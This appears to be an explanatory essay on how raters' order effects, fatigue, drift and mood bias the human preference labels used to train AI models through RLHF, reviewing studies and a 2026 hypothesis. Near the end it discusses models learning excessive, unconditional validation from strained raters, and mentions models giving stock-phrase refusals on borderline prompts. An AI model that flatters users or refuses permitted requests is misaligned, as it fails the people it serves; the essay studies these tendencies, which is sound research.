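Before chatbots, some researchers hoped that people could train robots with praise and punishment at each step. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed it behaving that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

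On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of this route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. They rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished the same step when it wasn't. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, because it depends on how the learner currently behaves. The averages for the alright and good conditions didn't differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that standards rise steadily with performance.

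They thought it could be useful because some learning algorithms need to know how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. This quantity is called the advantage, and people seemed to be supplying something close to it. Such feedback works if the algorithm applies it immediately to the learner being judged. In RLHF, however, developers may collect ratings over months, while the model improves, and then train one reward model on all of them.

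Suppose raters give an answer 5 points plus the difference between its quality and the recent average. The model's answers average 4 in quality in the first month and 7 by the third. An answer of quality 6 gets a score of 7 in the first month and 4 in the third, so the reward model receives contradictory scores for equally good answers. The average answer gets 5 in both months, so the average score doesn't reflect the model's improvement.

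### What cancels within a pair

Comparisons avoid this problem because a higher standard cancels within a pair, just as severity does. The effect of a brilliant answer in the previous pair also cancels if it makes both current answers look equally dull.

The previous item's effect doesn't cancel if it applies to only one of the two answers. For example, after several answers full of bullet points, a rater may find another one tedious and prefer an answer in plain prose. A tendency to press the same button as last time, or to alternate between left and right, doesn't cancel either, because it is a position bias. Both effects change b in the formula for a single comparison.

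Context might also change k, the rater's sensitivity. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* found that changing how often blue items appeared shifted the boundary people drew between colours. In a separate task that didn't involve naming colours, the mix of items also changed how similar the colours looked. If the same is true of answers, a rater who has seen mostly fluent ones might become better or worse at telling them apart.

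Contrast can also arise within a pair, because the rater usually reads one answer first. Suppose the second answer's rating drops by 0.1 points for every point by which the first is better than usual. If both answers are two points better than usual, the first gains a 0.2-point advantage, and if both are two points worse, the second gains it. A developer who counted how often raters chose the first answer might find no position bias, because these cases would cancel out. Sorting the pairs by quality before counting would reveal the effect.

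### What a random order fixes

Shuffling the items helps only if each rater gets a different shuffle. In Mathur and colleagues' translation data, all workers on a batch saw it in the same order. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging over 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because the same translations followed good ones for every worker. With a separate order for each worker, a translation would follow a good one for some workers and a bad one for others, and the bias would become random error. Kramer recommends a similar change in diving, where organisers draw the order at random once and keep it for every round.

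Randomizing the order does not remove the error from individual labels. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, and one reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. The paper suggests that these differences in context may explain some of the disagreement between annotators. With only one or two labels per pair, a developer has to rely on the errors averaging out over many pairs.

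Shuffling can also make an order effect look like a weak preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a model shouldn't learn from variation caused by presentation order, and that models of noisy choice don't distinguish this variation from a real but weak preference.

Shuffling the items also does not remove a change that affects all of them. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed 44,550 labels from 908 people, who each labelled up to 50 tweets. From the first tweet to the fiftieth, the chance of a "hate speech" label fell by about 2.8 percentage points and the chance of an "offensive" label by 4.5. Giving each person a different order would spread this decline evenly over the tweets, so comparisons between tweets would be fair, but the overall rate would still depend on how many tweets each person labelled.

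The same limit applies to labels from different days. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrasting phrases in research papers, one annotator called 5.6% of the 2026 examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The items were in random order, so the paper treats comparisons between groups of items as safer than the absolute rates.

Shuffling answers within a batch also doesn't help if all the raters share a reference point. If every answer in March comes from one version of a model and every answer in June comes from a better one, the June raters will all have seen stronger answers, regardless of order. Mixing answers from both versions in the same batches would keep the raters' standard steadier, but it could still rise if raters who use the latest chatbots at home come to expect more from every answer.

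## Do tired raters judge worse?

Shuffling the answers doesn't stop raters from getting tired over a long shift. "Fatigue" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence because any one could be real without the others. The vigilance decrement is a fall in attention, often within minutes, when people watch for something rare. Decision fatigue is the idea that making many hard decisions wears down judgment over hours. Drift is a change in a rater's standard over days or weeks, and it can happen even when the rater is alert.

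### Watching for something rare

During long watches, radar operators became less likely to notice enemy aircraft and ships on their screens. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported a similar decline in the laboratory. His volunteers watched a clock hand for occasional irregular movements and noticed fewer of them as time went on (*Beyond detection rate*, 2025). The decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it within the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, a paper on detecting the decline from brain recordings.

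A watcher who reports fewer targets may have become worse at distinguishing them from non-targets, or may want more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists have used signal detection theory to separate these explanations since the early 1960s (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Suppose a watcher initially reports 80% of targets and 10% of non-targets (false alarms), and later reports only 60% of targets. If false alarms stay at 10%, sensitivity (d′) has fallen from 2.12 to 1.53. If they drop to 3%, d′ has hardly changed and the watcher has only become more cautious. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) describes an argument that caution explains much of the decline, and that motivation and effort drive it.

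If that is right, much of the decline should disappear when people compare two answers, because a rater who has to pick one can't play safe by reporting nothing. The decline would still affect raters who flag harmful or false answers one at a time. The people who labelled tweets for Beck and colleagues applied the "hate speech" label less often as they went on. They may have grown more cautious, or they may have been noticing less.

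Reading mammograms for cancer screening resembles Mackworth's task in that nearly all the images are normal. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a randomised trial in England with data from over a million women. Pairs of readers judged mammograms in batches of about 35. In half of the pairs, both readers used the same order, so they read the same mammograms last. In the other half, one reader worked through the batch backwards. If attention fell during a batch, the pairs using opposite orders should have caught more cancers, because one reader would have read early the mammograms that the other read late.

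Reversing the order made no significant difference to the odds of detecting a cancer, which were 1.01 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06). Readers called back fewer women for further tests as a batch went on but didn't find fewer cancers, so they were probably raising fewer false alarms. Trained people doing important work may therefore not show the decline that appears reliably in volunteers watching a clock. But a batch of 35 is short, so we can't tell from this trial whether readers get worse by the eighth hour of work.

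Rating AI answers is probably most like watching a clock when raters search for rare flaws, such as one invented citation among dozens of answers with sound ones. Comparing answers usually isn't much like it, because every pair requires a decision.

### Judges before lunch

The most famous evidence for decision fatigue is a 2011 study of parole hearings in Israel. As Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) recount in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or just after a food break. The 2011 researchers argued that the order of cases was plausibly random and that tired judges fell back on the safe choice of leaving things as they were.

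The argument depends on that order. If prisoners without a lawyer tend to come last before a break and rarely get parole at any hour, approvals would fall before every break even if the judges never tired. The same could happen if granting parole takes longer than refusing it, because a judge with ten minutes left before lunch might choose a case that looks like a quick refusal. Critics have mainly argued that the study overestimated the effect, and later studies of courts have found evidence both for and against decision fatigue.

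Decision fatigue also drew support from ego depletion, the theory that self-control uses up a limited mental resource. In 2016, more than 20 laboratories jointly repeated an ego-depletion experiment and found an effect close to zero. The result weakened a popular explanation for decision fatigue, but people could still judge worse after hours of work for another reason, such as growing reluctance to make an effort.

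Most of the recent studies come from medicine. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. Researchers reported a significant effect in 45% of the cases where they tested statistically for decision fatigue. If there were no real effect and every test were reported, we would expect about 5%.

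This support is weaker than it sounds because the studies defined decision fatigue inconsistently, and a loose definition can fit almost any result. Researchers have counted it as evidence of decision fatigue both when doctors prescribe more antibiotics later in the day and when surgeons recommend fewer operations. Andersson and colleagues point out that researchers rarely committed to a prediction before looking at the data. A researcher who can choose the outcome, the measure of tiredness and the expected direction afterwards has many chances to find an apparent effect.

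### Nurses on overlapping shifts

Andersson and colleagues therefore fixed their predictions and analysis before they had access to the data, and a journal accepted the plan in advance, a format known as a registered report. The data came from 1177, a Swedish telephone service where specialist nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately").

The nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at about eight in the morning, 19.3% at about six in the evening and 21.1% at about midnight. This rise could reflect fatigue, but the people who phone at midnight may also be more seriously ill, and they can't go to a local clinic that has closed.

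To remove this problem, Andersson and colleagues compared nurses who were working at the same time, during the afternoon overlap between shifts. The morning nurses had on average worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups drew calls from the same queue in a practically random order, so their callers should have been alike. The service also rotated staff between the two shifts, so one shift is unlikely to have had stricter nurses. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break, using only breaks where the nurse had taken at least five calls in quick succession on each side.

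Andersson and colleagues based their predictions on an economic theory of attention similar to Zhang's. If tiredness makes gathering information take more effort, a nurse should gather less of it and rely more on prior expectations. They therefore predicted that tired nurses would more often give their default rating, the one they most often gave to that type of call. They also predicted higher ratings overall, because sending a caller to a doctor is the safe choice when a nurse is unsure.

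| Comparison | Prediction | Estimated effect of fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | More default ratings | Odds multiplied by 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| End of shift against start | Higher urgency | 0.05 standard deviations higher (−0.002 to 0.102) | 22 |
| Before a break against after | More default ratings | Odds multiplied by 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
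| Before a break against after | Higher urgency | 0.04 standard deviations lower (−0.103 to 0.020) | 48 |

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The 22 in the table means the data were 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

These Bayes factors make the evidence against fatigue look stronger than it is. To calculate them, Andersson and colleagues assumed that the possible effects of fatigue followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Urgency ratings can differ by at most 4 points, so this assumption gave more than two-thirds of the probability to effects that can't occur, and the fatigue hypothesis was bound to predict the data badly. With a standard deviation of 0.2 instead, the urgency estimate from the shift comparison gives a Bayes factor of about 2 in favour of fatigue.

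The intervals depend much less on this choice, and they are still evidence against a large effect. Even the upper end of the interval for most of a day's work is an increase in urgency of only about 0.15 points on the five-level scale. Andersson and colleagues had designed the test to detect an effect about twice that size, which was half the effect an earlier study had reported for decisions about surgery.

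They also list several limits. The nurses all worked for one organisation and used software that guides them through a caller's symptoms, which might protect them from the effects of tiredness. The researchers didn't ask the nurses how tired they felt, and had to infer shifts and breaks from call times, so time spent on paperwork could have been counted as a break.

A more serious limit for research on raters is that nobody knew the correct urgency of each call. A tired nurse could make more mistakes in both directions without changing the average. The share of default ratings might not reveal this either, since habit would raise it and random slips would lower it. The study is good evidence that long shifts don't push judgments strongly in one direction, but much weaker evidence about accuracy.

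### Scorers with an answer key

Testing companies can measure raters' accuracy directly by mixing in gold items, which are responses that experts have already scored. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A Study on The Impact of Fatigue on Human Raters*, used gold items to compare four shift patterns in the speaking section of TOEFL iBT, an English test. The 72 raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers, of which 5,446 had known scores. The shifts differed in total scoring time per day and in how long raters worked on a task without stopping.

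Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more productive, accurate and consistent. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours in three two-hour sessions, so shorter sessions are a plausible remedy. Of the evidence on tired raters, this most resembles preference rating, because the raters spent hours judging the quality of other people's language.

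The effect of working late seems to be much smaller. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to school students' short written answers, whose correct scores were known. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average error was about 0.16 points. Evening raters' errors were 0.012 points larger (95% interval 0.001 to 0.023), or about one extra one-point mistake in every 80 answers.

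Hours on the task can't explain this difference, because the evening shift lasted 3.75 hours and the day shift 6.5. Some evening raters may have arrived tired from another job. Raters also chose their shifts, so the evening raters may have differed from the day raters in other ways.

Differences between answers accounted for 22% of the variation in error, and lasting differences between raters for only 3%. The unexplained 71% would include momentary inattention, along with everything else that makes a particular rater misjudge a particular answer.

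Palermo also found no change in the raters' accuracy as a group over the days of scoring, although individual raters' accuracy varied considerably from day to day. Team leaders checked these raters' scores and gave them feedback throughout. As a group, raters supervised this way can evidently keep their accuracy steady for weeks, but unsupervised raters might not.

### Standards over weeks

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest decline in data labelling. Three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches of 500 to 0.60 in the last. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what random labelling would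 produce. With five possible labels, these scores correspond to two students agreeing on roughly 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that the students became less engaged. The students, especially two of them, tended to give the same label more times in a row as they went on. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. This is weak evidence of inattention, because even a careful annotator would average runs of about 1.6 labels if the tweets came in random order with the dataset's final mix of labels.

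Agreement depended most on how much time passed between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. It was 0.98 when all three labels came within a minute and 0.65 when they came more than a day apart. The delay doesn't make a tweet harder to read, so something else must have differed. The 901 times that all three students labeled a tweet within the same minute, they were working through the list in step and may well have been sitting together. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have discussed them.

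The average gap between the first and last label was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. The students may therefore have agreed more at the start partly because they labeled in shared sessions and had just discussed their disagreements in training. If so, the decline in agreement partly reflects how well they agreed when they worked alone.

The students may well have been tired from studying rather than from annotating. The sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came in the fifth batch, when they had tests and deadlines, and the seventh batch overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Also, with only three annotators, one distracted student affects two of the three pairs.

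Agreement could have fallen without anyone becoming less careful. The students disagreed most often about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. If each of them gradually settled on a different boundary between the two, agreement would fall even though all three remained attentive and consistent. To check for this, the researchers would have had to ask the students to rate some of the tweets a second time.

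*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* did include this check. Each of its two annotators relabelled 80 examples of contrasting phrases without being told which ones were repeats. One gave 61 of them the same label as before, and the other 67. Across both annotators, only nine of the changed labels moved into or out of the "annoying" category, with no clear direction. One annotator thought they were growing more annoyed as the work went on, but their overall rate of "annoying" labels didn't rise.

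The other annotator, whose rate nearly doubled between two batches labelled on different days, had a flat rate within each batch. Tiredness should build up during a batch and fade with rest, so a change in the annotator's standard seems more likely, although with so few annoying examples the jump could also be chance. The hidden repeats couldn't have revealed a change between batches, because both showings of each item were in the same batch. To check for drift, items have to be repeated on a different day.

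Crowd workers' accuracy has changed little over longer periods. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) examined months of work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking those questions and answers. The checkers also became about 25% faster. Workers' accuracy on their first five question-writing tasks predicted their final accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

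However, these workers could stop whenever they felt tired, and the less accurate ones could leave for good. Hata and colleagues saw workers leave in an experiment that varied the accuracy required for work to be accepted. A stricter requirement didn't make workers more accurate, but of the 267 who had to reach 96% and could see their own score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. Contractors with a quota or a fixed shift may not have that choice, so a developer who hires them should probably expect less stable accuracy.

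Accuracy also did not reflect some loss of effort. The descriptions of images became slightly more repetitive over time, and about 7% of workers ended up writing generic phrases that a checker would have to mark as correct because they would have been true of almost any picture.

### What a tired rater's errors look like

Fatigue could lower a rater's sensitivity (k), raise their lapse rate (ℓ) or strengthen their pull (b) towards one answer in the formula for a single comparison. The evidence for lower sensitivity comes mainly from radiologists who had worked a full day or night. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe one experiment in which 40 readers looked for broken bones in 60 cases, once before and once after a day in the clinic. The area under the curve, a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

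This measure is the chance that a reader finds a random case with a fracture more suspicious than a random case without one, which is the same as accuracy in a forced choice between the two. It doesn't depend on how cautious the reader is. A fall from 88.5% to 85.2% could mean that k dropped by about 14%, or that readers who had never lapsed before now guessed on about 9% of cases.

Easy cases should separate low sensitivity from lapses, as with pairs of answers, because lapses cause errors even when the case is easy. In a related experiment, radiologists who had just worked for eight hours detected major fractures as well as rested radiologists did, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.945 and 0.944. If major fractures are easier to see, this favours lower sensitivity over lapses, although the rested group came from earlier studies.

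Experience may partly protect raters from fatigue. In a test with chest scans, trainees' accuracy at finding lung nodules fell from 79% to 75% over a working day, while senior radiologists' accuracy didn't change. A night shift seems to reduce accuracy more than a day's work does. Twelve radiologists, some senior and some in training, scored 0.926 on bone X-rays during a normal day and 0.806 the morning after a night shift.

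Lapses are easier to see in quick, simple tasks. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for changes in accuracy within single sessions of CIFAR-10H. For this dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Average accuracy was 94.9%, and only 18 workers (0.7%) dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first half of the session and the second. If every worker had been steadily 95% accurate, chance would have produced about one such drop, so at least some of the 18 drops were probably real.

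One of these workers was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for around 20 pictures and then recovered completely. Guessing would give 10%, so this person had practically stopped looking. Half of the 18 passed the dataset's attention checks, which suggests that a few checks scattered through a session can easily miss a short lapse.

Long hours seem to make difficult judgments less accurate, especially after a full day or a night without sleep. The vigilance decrement is well established for people who watch for rare signals, but it didn't make the mammogram readers miss more cancers. There is no good evidence that decision fatigue pushes everyone towards safe or habitual choices within a few hours. Drift seems to vary from person to person, and the studies that report it can rarely rule out other causes.

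None of these people were comparing AI answers. If a working day did lower a rater's k by 14%, the careful rater with a k of 2 would pick the better of two answers one unit apart 84% of the time instead of 87%, and the reward model would learn a slightly smaller gap between them.

In the formula, a rater who lapses picks at random, but the outcome could be worse if tired raters take shortcuts instead. A rater who no longer reads answers to the end can still see which one is longer and how each begins. If tired raters rely on these cues, their judgments will be biased towards long answers with strong openings. A developer could test for this by comparing how often the same raters prefer the longer answer at the start and at the end of a shift.

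## Does a rater's mood change what they prefer?

A rater can be well rested and still be in a bad mood. Unlike an emotion such as anger, a mood isn't clearly about anything in particular. It is also milder and can last longer. Psychologists have proposed two main ways a mood could change a judgment. People may mistake the mood for a reaction to the thing they are judging, or the mood may change how carefully they think about it.

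### Mistaking a mood for an opinion

People often decide whether they like something by asking themselves how they feel about it. *Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010) treats this as a reasonable use of evidence, since a good joke does cause amusement. But people notice their feelings more easily than the causes of those feelings, so someone who is cheerful because the sun is out may think the joke cheered them up.

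If this account is right, a mood should stop affecting judgments once people have another explanation for it. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested this in two experiments, published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. The first took place in a small, dark, soundproofed room, with 61 undergraduates. Schwarz and Clore recalled twenty years later, in *Mood as Information*, that the students thought they were in a study of memory for sounds. Some students were first told that the room made people feel depressed and tense, some that it made people feel elated, and some nothing about its effects. While they waited for the memory test, they all wrote a detailed description of a happy or sad event from their lives, and then rated how satisfied they were with life in general.

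Writing about a sad event lowered students' satisfaction with their lives, unless they had been told that the room might make them sad. Those students were about as satisfied as a comparison group whose mood the experimenters had left alone. Sad students who had been told the room should cheer them up were even less satisfied than those who had been told nothing about it. In the happy groups, what students were told about the room made no difference.

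Mood seems to affect judgment through the feeling itself. A rival theory held that it works through memory, because sad people more easily remember sad things. But the students who blamed the room for their mood had also just spent a long time on a sad memory, and the memory had little effect on their ratings.

In the second experiment, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first asked, as an aside, how the weather was. Asking about the weather raised reported satisfaction on rainy days but did not change it on sunny days.

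### Rain and a million survey answers

*Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) points out that in the weather experiment, people called on sunny days rated their lives 1.7 points higher on a ten-point scale, more than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect. It had six groups of about 14 people, and ratings varied so much that a difference between two groups had to exceed roughly 1.3 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect was smaller than that, any significant estimate of it had to be exaggerated.

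Much larger datasets show almost no effect of weather on life satisfaction. Simonsohn cites an Australian survey with 90,000 observations, in which the effect was basically zero, and an American one with a million respondents, which showed no effect even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. But Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, found a statistically significant effect in two Canadian health surveys, especially among women and people in poor health. In a large survey, though, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

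These surveys don't refute the theory that people use moods as information. Schwarz and Clore proposed that rain lowers people's mood, which then lowers their rating of life satisfaction. Simonsohn notes that the weather's effect on mood is tiny, so the surveys barely test whether mood affects the rating. Schwarz pointed out to him that the surveys also didn't measure mood. The Australians had answered many other questions first and might already have blamed their mood on something else. Simonsohn finds this last defence unconvincing, because the students in 1983 had also been making judgments for hours before they were called.

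But if this defence is right and the weather hardly changes mood, then mood probably didn't produce the 1.7-point difference in 1983 either, and the theory loses its most famous everyday evidence.

Studies of mood itself are a better test. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) describes a later study that again linked current mood to ratings of well-being, using many questions about satisfaction and emotion. In other research, people rated their lives more highly after a small piece of luck, such as finding a coin in a copying machine. The paper doesn't give sizes for these effects, which could be far smaller than 1.7 points.

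Mood could affect ratings of AI answers more or less than it affects people's ratings of their lives as a whole. Västfjäll and colleagues argue that mood matters most when the thing being judged causes only a weak or mixed feeling. In their study of charitable giving, people in a good mood gave more than people in a bad mood to an unidentified victim, but not to a named person in a photograph. By that reasoning, a rater's mood should matter more for two bland meeting summaries than for an answer that makes the rater laugh or wince.

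### Sad people may read more carefully

The second mechanism is that mood can affect how carefully people think. In 1990, Schwarz and his colleagues gave happy and sad people strong or weak arguments for a position. The sad people thought the arguments through, and the happy people didn't. The researchers had expected the sad people to think about the arguments less, because they guessed that the need to explain sadness would leave less attention for other things. In 1988, another researcher had found that sadness weakens the halo effect, in which one attractive feature makes everything else about a person look better.

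Schwarz argues that a bad mood usually means something is wrong, so people attend to details, while a good mood suggests all is well, so they can rely on general impressions and what they already know. This would also explain why only the sad students in the 1983 study changed their ratings when they could blame the room for their mood, since working out the cause of a feeling takes analysis.

The benefit of sadness seems to depend on the task. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment* describes a meta-analysis in which people in a depressive mood generally judged themselves and complex problems more accurately, but other people less accurately. A rater in that mood might therefore be better at finding the flaw in a proof but worse at telling which of two replies would comfort a stranger.

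For preference labels, this mechanism would change the rater's sensitivity (k). It could also change the pull towards one answer (b) if a cheerful rater judges by tidy headings and a confident opening instead of checking the facts.

### When a good mood lowers a rating

People in a better mood don't always give higher ratings. Västfjäll and colleagues describe an experiment in which people spent time in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those from the pleasant room rated their lives as a whole more highly but were less satisfied with their housing. The room had improved their mood and also given them something to compare their housing with. In another experiment, people rated funny film clips more highly after a film that made them feel bad than after one that made them feel good.

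The effect of mood also depends on the question a rater is asked. The psychologist Leonard Martin and colleagues showed that readers who feel happy may conclude that a story meant to be sad has failed. Schwarz and Clore reply that the happy feeling still counts in the story's favour as entertainment, and that only the standard has changed, because readers are now judging whether the story is sad. Either way, a cheerful rater might mark down a eulogy that a sombre one would find moving.

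People can also overcorrect for their mood. According to Schwarz, someone who suspects that their mood is affecting a judgment will rely on other information if they have it. The students who blamed the room could do this because they knew a lot about their own lives. People without such information adjust the judgment itself, usually by too much. Warning raters about their moods might therefore replace one bias with its opposite, particularly on questions of taste.

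### What a mood does to a pair

A rater's mood can change which answer they prefer only if it affects their rating of one answer more than the other. A mood that raises both ratings equally cancels out of the comparison, as a rater's severity does.

A rater's mood may carry over to their opinion of whichever answer they evaluate first. In *Mood and Comparative Judgment*, Qiu and Yeung put 131 students in Singapore into a good or bad mood by having them write about a happy or unhappy event. The students then looked at photographs of three mango desserts, one after another, and chose one. Among the happy students, 49% chose the first dessert they saw, compared with 26% of the unhappy students. The order varied between students, so the appeal of a particular dessert can't explain the difference.

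A second version, with 55 students, is closer to a preference label because it offered only two desserts. The first dessert was chosen by 69% of happy students and 38.5% of unhappy students. Qiu and Yeung propose that people read their mood as a reaction to the first option they evaluate, then discount it when evaluating the others because they have already attributed it to the first.

In the formula for a single comparison, the two-dessert result amounts to a difference of about 1.3 in b between happy and unhappy people. That would be a position bias large enough to outweigh a real quality difference of one unit for a rater with a k of 1. But the sample was small, and the difference of 30 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 56. The test of whether mood affected ratings of the first dessert more than ratings of the second was also not statistically significant.

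Which AI answer would benefit is also hard to predict. When people saw every option before evaluating any, a good mood favoured the last one instead. Qiu and Yeung expected this when options differ in their descriptions and not just their looks, as AI answers usually do. If developers randomise the order of the answers separately for each rater, either bias mostly becomes random error.

Randomising the order doesn't help if a mood makes raters favour one kind of answer. An anxious rater might prefer the more cautious of two medical answers, and a lonely rater might prefer the warmer of two replies, wherever it appears on the screen. Suppose answer A is half a unit better than answer B, but B is two units warmer. Ignoring lapses, a rater with a k of 2 who gives no extra credit for warmth picks A 73% of the time. If distress makes the same rater add 0.4 units of quality for every unit of warmth,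 B comes out 0.3 units ahead, and the rater picks A only 35% of the time. If many raters share the distress, collecting more labels won't average out its effect.

### Do distressed raters reward comfort?

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose one such bias, which they call correlated rater state bias. It starts with a rater state shift, a systematic and sustained change in a rater's state during the work, shaped by working conditions and wider pressures. The shift becomes a rater state confound when the label reflects that state instead of a stable judgment of quality. The bias is correlated when raters who work under the same conditions develop the same confound.

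They hypothesize that raters under sustained psychological strain prefer answers that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, mirror their emotional language and dwell on the emotion before offering advice. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity". Suppose a user writes that their father died last week and they can't sleep. One answer spends three paragraphs on how devastating the loss must be. The other offers sympathy in a sentence or two, then suggests ways to sleep and mentions a bereavement service. If they are right, raters will choose the first answer more often when under strain than when not.

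Distressing material could strain raters in two ways. Some raters may also label violent or abusive material for safety teams and still be distressed when they compare answers. If so, their choices should depend on their earlier assignments. The comparisons may also include prompts about self-harm, abuse or violence, in which case preferences should shift within a session as the share of such prompts rises. Reporters and researchers have documented severe strain among content moderators and safety labellers, but it's unclear from public sources how many of these workers also compare answers.

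The psychological argument combines two ideas. The first is that people use their feelings as information. By itself, this predicts only that distressed raters will dislike both answers more, which wouldn't change which one they prefer. The second, from attachment theory, is that distress makes people seek closeness and safety. The prediction that distressed raters will prefer validating answers depends on this second idea. Attachment theory concerns what distressed people want for themselves, so the prediction also assumes that raters would choose the same for somebody else.

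Some other research on mood suggests the opposite. If sadness makes people read more carefully, strained raters might be quicker to notice that three paragraphs of sympathy contain no help. They could also become less sympathetic, since a breakup may look trivial to someone who has spent the morning labelling descriptions of murder.

The timing of the distress may also matter. A rater who has just read a horrifying prompt knows why they are upset and can discount the feeling. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may influence unrelated judgments most after it has faded into an irritable mood with no obvious source. If distress works the same way, it could affect the comparisons a rater makes an hour later more than the one they make right after the prompt.

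### Five predictions and their rivals

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and compare them with what they would expect if training had simply made models warmer and more agreeable on every topic.

| | If strained raters influenced the model | If training raised warmth in general |
|---|---|---|
| Raters over time | The longer raters' exposure to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Preferences stay stable |
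| Kinds of prompt | The pattern is strongest for trauma and loneliness, and weakest for neutral questions | Warmth rises about equally everywhere |
| Differences between models | Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | No specific prediction |
| Validation and advice | Much more validation than advice for users in distress | A balance of the two |
| Borderline safety prompts, such as mentions of suicidal thoughts | More supportive engagement | More refusals, often in stock phrases |

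They measure the balance in the fourth row as (V + 1)/(R + 1), where V is the number of validating moves in an answer and R is the number of redirecting moves, such as suggesting a coping strategy or a service. An answer with five validating moves and one redirecting move scores 3, while one with two validating moves and three redirecting moves scores 0.75.

Only the first prediction is about raters; the other four are about finished models, where many things besides the raters' mood could produce the same pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list several: a company may want its model to be emotionally engaging, features such as a voice may make it seem warmer, users may read feelings into it, and system prompts or later training may change its manner.

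The comparison in the table is also too weak a test of the hypothesis. Hardly any developer would want a model to answer a grieving user and a tax question with equal warmth. If the instructions told raters to reward sympathy for upset users and brevity for everyone else, the second prediction, and perhaps the fourth, would hold even if every rater were content. The same would be true if raters believed, even in a good mood, that a bereaved person needs comfort before advice.

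There is no direct data on the hypothesis yet. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't claim evidence that any preference rater underwent such a change, or that one affected any particular model. Their planned pilot study would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts from three versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open language model, saved at successive stages of training. It would test whether their measures of validation and advice are reliable and whether the results change between stages, but it couldn't show why they change. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons in Tülu's training, so the pilot could at most reveal a style passing from one model to another.

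### An experiment on strained raters

A proper test has to vary the raters' strain and keep the answers they rate the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral conditions and under induced stress, and raters with and without clinical training in regulating emotions. They note that such studies would need ethical review because the material could retraumatise people.

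A company whose staff already alternate between safety labelling and preference rating could run the test without exposing anyone to extra distress. For one week, a random half of the staff would label violent or abusive material while the other half labelled something harmless. Everyone would then compare the same pairs of answers. Later, the groups would swap assignments and judge new pairs, so that each rater's choices could be compared across the two conditions. The answers in a pair would be equally accurate and long, and differ only in how soon they moved from validation to advice. Some prompts would be about grief or loneliness and others about neutral matters. If the hypothesis is right, a week of distressing work will lead raters to choose the more validating answer more often, mainly when the prompt is about grief or loneliness.

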